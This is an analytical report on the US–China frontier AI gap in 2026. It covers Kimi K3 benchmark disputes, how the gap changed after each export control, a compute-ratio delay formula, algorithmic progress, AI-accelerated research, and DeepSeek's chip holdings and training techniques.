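Both estimates use release dates. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, so counting from then would add six weeks to the forward gap. But Moonshot must also have had Kimi K3 for some time before releasing it, and a fair comparison should use the same kind of date for both companies. Using internal dates for both lengthens the gap only if American companies hold their models back longer than Chinese ones do. scaling01 thinks they do, because they test for safety more thoroughly, and suggests this could add about a month.

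### The dispute over Kimi K3

Many observers concluded from Kimi K3 that China had caught up. Axios ran an article titled *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI" (Flanders-China, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). According to Fortune (2026), analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. A more cautious estimate, in the newsletter Interconnects, was that the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5 months.

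The test results support both sides:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best American result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Front-end code (votes) | 1,679 | 1,631 |
| Artificial Analysis index | 57 | 60 |
| AA-Briefcase (office work) | 1,543 | 1,574 |
| FrontierMath, hardest level | about 39% | close to 90% |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 32% | 76% |
| Simulated attack on a company network | step 17 of 32 | step 28.5 of 32 |

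The hacking results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser, the best American models achieved the most serious kind of attack on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have learned general skills from American models that refuse to help with hacking. Whatever the reason, its hacking results are a poor guide to its general level.

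Moonshot's own results are more favorable to K3. Across the 35 benchmarks it reported, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested agent tasks or image understanding, and none tested hacking or long documents. A developer can report accurate scores and still favor its own model by choosing which tests to include.

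Private tests often show a larger gap because developers cannot train on the questions or tune a model to them. But Chinese models sometimes do well on private tests too. Kimi K3 came second only to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes as a fully private set of realistic office tasks. K3 seems to have been close to the frontier in office work and web programming, but well behind it in advanced mathematics and hacking.

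The two broad scales disagree even when the gap is measured in months. On Artificial Analysis' index, scaling01 puts K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's scale. The Epoch figure is better evidence of general ability, but it is less precise than it looks. The 90 percent range for K3's score runs from 153.9 to 158.2, roughly from GPT-5.2's score to GPT-5.5's. Going by those models' release dates, K3 could be three to seven months behind, and even three months is too long to say it has caught up.

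K3 also seems to have followed the earlier trend, since its preliminary score on Epoch AI's scale lies exactly on the Chinese trend line, according to thezvi's blog post *On Kimi K3*. If so, the surprise in July came less from a sudden Chinese acceleration than from which models American companies were selling to the public that week. scaling01 thought these companies were holding back stronger models and expected the impression of parity to disappear once they released them.

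### From July to December 2026

The gap kept narrowing for a while on some measures. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap was 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a lag of four months, according to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

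According to the Chinese business site Huxiu, in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), no Chinese model was in the top ten of Artificial Analysis' index on 8 December. The highest-scoring Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, had 47 points, 18 fewer than Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been four points.

Part of that rise comes from a new version of the index, which gives private questions 60 percent of the weight and complex agent tasks 55 percent. The last part of the rise looks more like a real change in the models. In a little over a month, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, widening the gap from 12 points to 18. This fits scaling01's July explanation but counts against scaling01's projection that Chinese models would overtake American ones on the index in late 2027.

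A wider gap in points does not necessarily mean a longer lag in months. If American models had always improved by seven points every five weeks, an 18-point gap would equal a lag of about three months. They have probably improved more slowly for most of the year, so the true lag is likely to be longer. Calculating it requires the date on which an American model first scored 47, which the article does not give.

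The cost comparison also shifted against Chinese models. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task, about half as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Huxiu reports that in December another Chinese model, GLM-5.4, cost $5.08 per task and scored 42, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 57. Comparing capability alone would miss this change, but one expensive model does not show that all Chinese models have become expensive.

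### Whether the gap changed after each control

If the controls had a quick effect, the gap should have widened soon after Washington tightened them and narrowed after it loosened them. The record is easy to misread in both directions:

| Change in the rules | What happened to the gap | Why this is weak evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022: first chip rule | unknown | Epoch AI's series starts in January 2023 |
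| November 2023: tighter thresholds | rose from at least 8 months to 14 by May 2024 | it had been growing since GPT-4 appeared in March 2023 |
| April 2025: H20 sales stopped | about 8 months by December | OpenAI released o3 in the same month |
| January 2026: H200 sales allowed | fell from over 9 months to under 6 | Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 only 12 days later |
| November 2026: limits on renting | 18 points in December, up from 12 | new American models caused most of the rise |

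The gap was already growing by a month every month before the rule, and it kept growing at that rate until a Chinese model passed GPT-4. So the rise after November 2023 may not show an effect, though it looks like the best case for one. The fall in January 2026 came too soon for the H200 to have caused it. The renting rule had been in force for less than three weeks when Huxiu's article appeared, and existing rentals were still in their grace period.

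Over a longer period the gap narrowed. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten in its earlier tests. Clark (2026) adds in *Import AI 465* that GLM-5.2's performance on 70 narrow tests was closest to that of an American model released 4.3 months earlier, and that it was further behind on long tasks. Most of the earlier tests date from 2025, when Chinese firms had the least access to legal chips. The narrowing counts against a claim that the controls would steadily widen the gap within two or three years, though the gap might have closed completely without the controls.

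Several causes can produce the same gap in months. The gap could have narrowed because rented and smuggled chips supplied enough computing power, because better algorithms made up for a shortage, or because Chinese developers copied from American models. It could have widened in late 2026 because Chinese developers were short of chips, or because American companies released models they had been holding back. A delay at one company whose chip supply has clearly changed would be better evidence of the controls' effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and expects that to become a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

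## Work out what delay a chip shortage should cause

The measured gap, which averages seven months, is easier to interpret alongside an estimate of the delay a chip shortage should cause. A rough estimate requires the compute ratio, which was about 6 to 1 at the end of 2025, and the yearly growth of computing power.

### More chips, with diminishing returns

Developers get better models by training with more computing power, but each gain costs more than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use Epoch AI's data to estimate the relationship. In points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, it is roughly:

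points gained = 6.5 × ln(factor by which training compute grows)

Doubling the computing power adds 4.5 points, and multiplying it by ten adds 15. Going from 10,000 chips to 20,000 therefore helps as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000, which takes ten times as many extra chips.

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given score. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with a fifth of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-4. Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored 145 points, compared with 126 for GPT-4, released in March 2023.

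### The delay formula

delay in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth of compute)

If American computing power grows fivefold a year and is now 25 times China's, it was at China's present level two years ago, because 5 × 5 = 25. The logarithms do the same sum for less convenient numbers. For a ratio of 7 to 1:

ln 7 ÷ ln 5 = 1.95 ÷ 1.61 = 1.21 years, or 14.5 months

The same sum gives about 8 months for a ratio of 3 and 18.5 months for a ratio of 12. (All three ratios come from Rhodium Group's scenarios.)

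Fivefold is still the best figure for the growth of training runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives it as the yearly average for leading language models since 2020, and Epoch AI puts the 90 percent range at four to six. But the ratios compare all the AI chips available to each country, and that total grows more slowly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's own grew about fourfold a year. The ratio and the growth rate should describe the same thing, so threefold is the better figure for national totals:

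| Compute ratio | Threefold growth (all AI chips) | Fourfold (OpenAI's chips) | Fivefold (training runs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 12 months | 9.5 months | 8 months |
| 6 | 19.5 months | 15.5 months | 13.5 months |
| 7 | 21 months | 17 months | 14.5 months |
| 12 | 27 months | 21.5 months | 18.5 months |

Slower growth gives a longer delay, because the leader was at the follower's present level longer ago. Growth could well slow soon. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the leading machines grew only 2.5-fold a year, and that developers made up part of the difference by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that training times have grown 1.4-fold a year and will reach about nine months by around 2027, beyond which longer runs stop making economic sense. If training times stop growing, fivefold annual growth becomes 3.6-fold, and a sixfold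 shortage causes a delay of 17 months instead of 13.5. Developers could avoid the slowdown by adding chips faster.

Doubling the ratio adds about five months to the delay at fivefold annual growth and seven and a half at threefold, whatever the ratio was before. Rhodium Group expects strict enforcement to double the ratio in 2027, from 6 to 12. By this formula, that would eventually add five to seven and a half months to the delay.

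The formula can also divide an existing delay between causes. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones, and that the controls made computing power about 60 percent more expensive for them. By these estimates, American companies could buy 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 times as much computing power. At fivefold growth, the lower spending accounts for about ten months of delay and the higher price for three and a half. The controls' share is larger if McGuire is right that Chinese companies spend little mainly because they cannot get chips.

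### Why the measured gap is shorter

For a ratio of 6, the formula gives 13.5 to 19.5 months, about two to three times the average gap that Epoch AI measured. One reason is that the formula treats a Chinese laboratory's algorithms as being as far behind as its chips. In fact Chinese researchers read the same papers as American ones and can use a published method straight away. If algorithms spread at once, the sum becomes:

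delay in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(growth of compute × growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Suppose that algorithms improve threefold a year, meaning that a given result takes a third as much computing power as it did a year earlier. The leader's effective computing power then grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year, and the delay falls to about eight months. Other corrections also change the result, starting from a ratio of 6 and fivefold growth:

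| Change to the assumptions | Sum | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | ln 6 ÷ ln 5 | 13.5 months |
| Algorithms spread at once | ln 6 ÷ ln 15 | 8 months |
| Algorithms arrive six months late | (ln 6 + 0.5 × ln 3) ÷ ln 15 | 10.5 months |
| Copying saves two-thirds of the computing power | ln 2 ÷ ln 5 | 5 months |
| China pools its chips in one laboratory | ln 1.5 to ln 2, ÷ ln 5 | 3 to 5 months |
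| A Chinese laboratory has a tenth of its rival's chips | ln 10 ÷ ln 5 | 17 months |
| Chinese firms have no rented chips | ln 8 to ln 13, ÷ ln 5 | 15.5 to 19 months |

A country's chips are not all available for one training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project imagined China pooling 10 percent of the world's computing power in one project while the leading American company had 15 to 20 percent. This pooling is why it expected China to trail by only three to six months despite a fivefold national shortage. CSIS also thinks China will probably pool its chips, so that at least one laboratory comes close to matching American training runs.

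Individual US and Chinese laboratories now differ more in computing power than the national totals suggest. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The short gap between such companies' models is therefore harder to explain.

Copying probably explains part of it. In what it calls a weak guess, Epoch AI says that training on a stronger model's outputs makes up for a several-fold shortage but not a tenfold one. Copying also takes time. A laboratory that understood a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. American laboratories can also learn from Chinese models that anyone can download.

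The ratio of 6 already counts smuggled and rented chips on China's side, so they need no further correction. An assessor who counts only chips inside China will get a higher ratio and overestimate the delay.

Many combinations of corrections give the measured average delay of seven months, so matching it does not show which causes produced the delay. For example, a tenfold shortage that copying reduces to fivefold, with algorithms that spread immediately, gives ln 5 ÷ ln 15 years, or seven months. The formula is better for estimating how much a change in supply should affect the gap than for estimating the gap's size.

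Scores on Epoch AI's index offer a partial check. At the end of 2025 the best American model, Gemini 3 Pro, had 154.0 points, and the best Chinese one, Qwen3-Max, had 145.3. By the relationship in Cunningham and colleagues, a shortage of just under fourfold would cause this 8.7-point gap. That is somewhat less than the sixfold shortage in chips, but the margins of error on the two scores overlap, so the comparison is only suggestive. The length of the gap in months also depends on the pace of progress. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, compared with 6 points a year for other models. The gap is seven and a half months at the faster pace and would have been 17 months at the slower one.

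### How fast algorithms improve, and for whom

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list studies that put it at 3-fold, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds four- to eightfold, with wide margins of error, one of which runs from no progress to tenfold. If the shortage is sixfold and algorithms spread immediately, the delay is just over nine months with twofold annual progress and five and a half months with tenfold.

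These figures usually assume that a better algorithm helps a small training run as much as a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. An earlier study had found that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main improvements from a small model, one at a time and together, and could account for less than a tenfold gain.

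They then trained models of several sizes and found that switching from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, which underlies today's language models, grew more valuable with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a factor of several hundred. They calculated that a better balance between model size and the amount of data also mattered more at scale. Together, the two changes account for 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

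If this is right, much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from running old ideas with more computing power. A Chinese laboratory can copy the ideas, but it needs the chips to get the full benefit. The shared part of algorithmic progress is then slower than threefold a year, and the expected delay rises back from 8 months towards 13.5. The evidence is thin for large models, since the largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than any leading model. The experiments also did not test data selection or the newer training methods behind reasoning models.

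### Starving a rival of experiments

Most of the computing power that developers spend on research never goes into a finished model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compare three companies. The periods differ slightly, and the last column follows from the other two:

| Company | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs | Everything else |
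| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |

"Everything else" includes running experiments, generating training data and developing unreleased models. OpenAI spent over 20 times as much on it as Z.ai and about 40 times as much as MiniMax. A follower should need fewer experiments because it can see what worked for the leader. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits that idea but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it is right.

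Whether a shortage could stop China from inventing better algorithms depends partly on how much computing that work takes. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) collected 36 innovations used in pretraining, the long first stage of training, for two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated how many operations the original researchers had used and how fast their hardware was. A quarter needed almost no operations, because they only rearranged an existing calculation.

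Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap on computing power. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half, and so would a limit set at the number of operations used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The transformer was developed on one machine with eight chips, whose combined speed was less than a tenth of a single H100's. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough hardware.

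This is convincing for the discovery of any one idea. Chinese firms have the equivalent of two to three million H100s, and under any plausible rule they would still have far more than eight. But the method counts only successful experiments in published papers, so it misses most of the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model. Work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that those checks matter, because an improvement that helps mainly at scale can look unimpressive in a small test.

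The hardware required is also growing. On Barnett's trend, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. Among innovations that use a significant number of operations, the median will need 10²⁴ operations, which would take those chips roughly a month at 40 percent of their peak speed. A laboratory that sets aside 20,000 H100s for research could run 20 such projects at once, and one with 100,000 could run 100. A shortage on this scale would let Chinese researchers try any idea they liked, but fewer ideas each month. They would presumably drop the least promising ones first, so running a fifth as many experiments should reduce their discoveries by less than four-fifths.

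### Serving users

The delay formula does not apply to inference. Suppose a company has enough chips to generate 100 million answers a day, but its users want 200 million. It can turn away new customers, raise its price until demand halves, make everyone wait, or give users a smaller model. An examiner who sends 5,000 questions uses 0.005 percent of that daily capacity and still gets the full model, so the shortage does not change the benchmark score.

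RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that China's limited total computing capacity restricts how many leading AI companies the country can support, how many models they can train at once and how widely they can deploy them.

Signs of rationing are hard to trace to the controls because chips are scarce everywhere. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent worldwide in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mostly to buying by OpenAI and Anthropic. A price rise in China is therefore evidence of the controls' effect only to the extent that it exceeds the rise abroad. Low revenue is also ambiguous evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. They may lack the chips to serve more customers, but they also charge low prices and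 give many models away.

A shortage of chips for inference can still hold back later models. A company that has to turn customers away has less money for its next data centre. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company used its growing income to reserve more chips. Newer training methods also use inference directly, because the model writes many answers to a problem and learns from the ones a checker marks as correct.

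### AI that speeds up AI research

A compute lead could become more valuable as developers use AI to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Rhodium Group describes two camps. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls argue that the United States has a limited time to use its lead before AI can build its own successors, and that delaying tighter controls would waste this opportunity. Jensen Huang and other opponents of tighter controls see recursive self-improvement as a normal step in AI development.

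The speedup is real. Staff at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures AI abilities, calculates that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, if the new code is as good as the old. Others at METR disagree. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated in October that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace and that AI caused about 80 percent of the speedup. When METR included other companies' models, the pace was only 1.4 times the earlier one.

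Cunningham and colleagues ask whether such gains can produce further gains. They estimate that one more point on Epoch AI's index raises research productivity by about 9 percent, and that algorithms improve in proportion. That improvement then adds 6.5 × 0.09, or about 0.6 of a point, which in turn adds another 0.3. The gains keep shrinking and, with the original point, total about 2.4 points. At 15 percent, each point would produce another full point, and progress would keep accelerating without any more chips or staff. The 9 percent estimate is rough, but the figure has been rising.

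If the leader keeps its discoveries secret, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research lengthens the delay from a chip shortage, even if the loop fades out. For example, a sixfold shortage causes a delay of eight months when both sides' algorithms improve threefold a year. If AI then doubles the speed of the leader's research, its algorithms improve ninefold a year while the follower's still improve threefold, and after one year the effective shortage is 18-fold. The backward gap, the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, rises only to nine months (ln 18 ÷ ln 45). The forward gap, the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's current level, rises to nearly 13 months (ln 18 ÷ ln 15). Release dates show only the backward gap, so an assessment based on them alone would miss most of the change.

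Unreleased models also matter because a company can use them for research before selling them. Tang Jie, chief scientist at Zhipu AI, warned in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that the gap may be widening because American companies have many such models.

However, the gains may leak to Chinese laboratories through papers, hired researchers and copied outputs. Faster progress would then shorten the delay for any given ratio. The gains may also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI could quickly improve the parts of training where results are easy to check, after which the remaining parts would limit further progress.

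Chips could be the bottleneck in AI research, since researchers still need them to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fits two models to data from AI companies and gets opposite results. Extra researchers can largely replace computing power in the first model, but hardly at all in the second, which allows for experiments growing along with the largest AI models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also calls the evidence mixed.

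This kind of bottleneck weakens the case for a sudden, decisive American lead, but chips remain just as important. In the AI Futures Project's model, having a thousand times as many top researchers speeds up progress only 25-fold, because they run short of computing power for experiments. If that is roughly right, China could not make up for a chip shortage by hiring more people or by running more copies of an AI researcher, which would also need chips.

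## DeepSeek: what its models show about the controls

Both sides of the argument over the controls cite DeepSeek more than any other Chinese laboratory. It released its V3 model in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Within days, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one trading session. DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls, at a stated cost of $5.6 million.

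### Which chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund that was buying AI chips long before the controls. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded the fund and runs DeepSeek, has said that the fund grew from one chip to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. By mid-2022 it had more than 10,000 A100s, then the best AI chip on the market, according to a *Financial Times* report that CSIS cites. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had as many.

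DeepSeek's next important chip was the H800, which Nvidia could sell in China for about a year. Government sources told CSIS that they had instead expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and Nvidia to need years to design a replacement. They did not realise that Nvidia can switch off parts of a finished chip by blowing tiny fuses, a feature that lets it sell chips with small defects. Nvidia turned A100s into A800s this way, and the H800 needed only minor redesign. Former officials said the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022, but the new rule came ten months later.

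Nobody outside the company knows DeepSeek's total stock. In early 2025 SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, put the holdings of DeepSeek and High-Flyer at these levels or higher:

| Chip | When Nvidia could sell it to China | Number | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | until October 2022 | 10,000 | 3,150 |
| H800 | until late 2023 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H20 | until April 2025, later with a licence | 30,000 | 4,500 |
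| H100 | never | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | | 60,000 | 27,650 |

The most contentious question is whether DeepSeek used H100s. Some Chinese news reports claim that it trained R1 on them, and CSIS points out that the company would have reason to hide this. The claim that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s is credible, because many of the model's design choices suit chips with slow links between them. That does not rule out the use of H100s elsewhere in the company.

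According to Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*, Liang gave investors a lower figure in 2026, saying DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 H100s, much of it added in the previous two months. He and SemiAnalysis cannot both be right unless High-Flyer keeps some of the chips for itself or Liang left some out.

The difference between the two totals affects how much the controls seem to have slowed DeepSeek's purchases. Measured from 10,000 A100s in mid-2022, computing power grew about 2.4-fold a year to early 2025 by SemiAnalysis' total, and 1.6-fold a year to May 2026 by Liang's. From 2019 to 2022 the number of chips slightly more than doubled each year, and computing power probably grew faster because newer chips were better. Both totals are compatible with a slowdown after 2022, but only Liang's implies a sharp one.

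### What the $5.6 million paid for

The cost figure comes from DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which assumes a rental price of $2 for one H800 for one hour:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (refining the finished model's answers) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
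| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, so pretraining took 2,664,000 GPU-hours ÷ 2,048 ÷ 24 = 54 days. The reported cost is plausible, but it covers only one successful run. DeepSeek notes in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and, apparently, the cost of building the R1-type model whose reasoning DeepSeek used to refine V3.

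Buying the hardware costs far more than renting it for two months. At Allen's prices, 2,048 chips would cost $51 million to $123 million. SemiAnalysis estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on AI servers in total, nearly 300 times the famous figure.

The missing experiments matter most when comparing V3's cost with an American laboratory's budget. If final runs took the same share of research computing at DeepSeek as at the companies Denain and Wu studied (10 to 23 percent), the research computing behind V3 cost roughly $25 million to $58 million. That is more than the headlines suggested, but still only about 1 percent of what OpenAI spent.

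### Four techniques, and whether the controls caused them

The H800's main weakness was its slow links to other chips. If that weakness drove DeepSeek's engineering, the company's techniques should mainly reduce communication between chips. Techniques that save arithmetic or memory are worthwhile on any chip, although a company with too few chips has more reason to develop them.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token (a word or part of a word). The token goes through the eight highest-scoring experts and one shared expert that always runs. Each token therefore uses only about an eighteenth of the model's parameters, 37 billion of 671 billion. If the router kept choosing the same experts, the chips holding them would fall behind while others sat idle, so after each training step DeepSeek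 slightly lowers the scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones.

Kumar and Sahu present this design as a way to compensate for weaker chips, but mixtures of experts predate the 2022 rule. The V3 report cites work on them from 2017 and 2021. The design also suits the H800 rather badly. Each token has to be sent to whichever chips hold its experts, which puts more traffic on the links between chips, the one part that the 2022 rule had made worse. Developers have sufficient reason to use the method even without export controls, because it reduces the amount of arithmetic, which costs money everywhere.

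Another technique reduces the memory a model needs while generating text. For every earlier token in a conversation, a model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. In long conversations these lists fill the chip's memory. DeepSeek compresses both into one short list and rebuilds the full versions when needed. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), this cuts the stored data by up to 93.3 percent, so the same space can hold up to 15 times as much text. American companies serving long conversations on H100s had the same reason to compress this data.

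DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Because 8 bits cover a narrow range, software scales each group of numbers so that the largest one fits, but a single huge value then pushes the rest towards zero. DeepSeek limits this effect by scaling numbers in small groups, 128 at a time for the data passing through the model. It also moves running totals to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 steps, and keeps sensitive parts such as the router at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit version's. The controls are unlikely to have caused this shift to 8-bit arithmetic, since the H800 kept its full 8-bit speed. Nvidia had also announced support for fine-grained scaling in its next generation of chips, so the industry was already moving this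 way.

The work on slow links is the best candidate for an effect of the controls. DeepSeek's servers hold eight chips each. Data moves at 160 GB/s inside a server and 50 GB/s between servers, and spreading the experts over many servers meant about as much time on communication as on computing. DeepSeek's engineers reduced the problem in several ways:

- They allowed each token to go to at most four servers. It crosses the slow network once per server, and the faster internal links take it to the right chips.
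- They wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that pairs two pieces of work so that one computes while the other's data is travelling.
- They reserved 20 processing units on each chip for managing the traffic.
- They saved enough memory to avoid splitting single calculations across several chips, a common method that needs very fast links.

Even this example does not show the effect of the controls alone. Nvidia had slowed the links inside the server, but the slowest part of DeepSeek's system was the network between servers, which American engineers also have to work around.

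Other Chinese companies face the same rules, so comparing them with DeepSeek helps test whether the controls made it efficient. According to an unverified transcript in Huxiu's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), Liang told investors that running a model probably costs Alibaba or Tencent several times as much as it costs DeepSeek, because they lack its optimisations. He is hardly a neutral judge of his rivals, but if he is right, scarcity alone does not make a company efficient. High-Flyer's background in fast computerised trading, where billionths of a second can matter, probably contributed to DeepSeek's efficiency. American laboratories recruit engineers from that industry for the same skills.

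Liang gives scarcity some credit for DeepSeek's ability to cut costs. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, he says American laboratories have not developed the same ability because they do not have to. Scarcity probably made such savings more valuable to DeepSeek, which was unusually good at finding them.

### Four readings of V3 and R1

| Reading | Best evidence | Weak point |
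| --- | --- | --- |
| The controls failed | V3 was comparable to the best American models of about six months earlier | It used chips that the 2022 rule allowed |
| The controls had not yet taken effect | Nvidia sold H800s legally until late 2023 | Later models have to show a loss |
| Scarcity made DeepSeek inventive | V3's methods for slow links | The other main techniques save things that the H800 did not lack |
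| DeepSeek would have gone further with more chips | Liang says that chips limit the size of its models | It also had to be able to pay for them |

These readings are mostly compatible. CSIS combines the first two, attributing much of DeepSeek's success to the "lagging impact" of a flawed first rule. That explanation seems right for V3.

A chip shortage can also make a company more efficient and still leave it worse off. If the company gets three times as much computing from each chip as its rival does but has a tenth as many chips, its effective computing power is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 of the rival's. DeepSeek publishes its methods, and American companies were adapting them within weeks of R1's release, so its efficiency advantage shrinks while the difference in chips remains. A critic who claims that the controls backfired must show that the efficiency gains outweigh the missing chips and that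 rivals cannot copy them.

### More money than chips

Liang's most detailed remarks on chip supply come from a four-hour meeting with investors, which one file dates to 20 May 2026. Records of the meeting spread online in July, but neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed them. Huxiu warns that speech-recognition software and AI produced the text of its version, so figures may be wrong. Wallstreetcn's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切* carries a similar record obtained by Tencent's technology news site. Tencent was well placed to get one because it had put 10 billion yuan into the funding round. *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended its next round after the remarks went viral, which suggests that they were at least roughly genuine.

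DeepSeek had just raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion. Liang said that it would buy as many chips as it could at a reasonable price, but that spending even 20 billion yuan in 2026 would be a triumph for its purchasing department. At Allen's prices, 20 billion yuan would buy 50,000 to 120,000 Nvidia chips, several times as many as DeepSeek had. In December, Leong (2026), in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*, described DeepSeek and Moonshot as still having more money than they could spend on computing power.

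A buyer that has cash but cannot get chips is strong evidence of a real shortage, but Washington did not cause all of it. Beijing was blocking H200s that Washington would license, and by April Nvidia had not sold any to China, according to the US commerce secretary, quoted by Kumar and Sahu. Before 2026, DeepSeek's shortage was also partly its own choice, because Liang had refused outside investment. He said the gap with American laboratories exists because Chinese companies cannot get the chips and invest much less.

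Liang Wenfeng's estimates of the delay vary. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports 6 to 18 months. In the Wallstreetcn record, he also describes being two years behind, with a twentieth of the computing power. The delay formula gives 22 months for a twentyfold shortage at fivefold yearly growth, or 13 months if algorithms spread immediately. Both results fall within the range of his estimates, but that range is so wide that almost any result would.

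Liang was clearer about size, saying that DeepSeek works out how large a model its chips allow it to train. He said a model as large as today's biggest would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s. At half an H100 each, the Huawei chips would equal 100,000 H100s, five times DeepSeek's stock.

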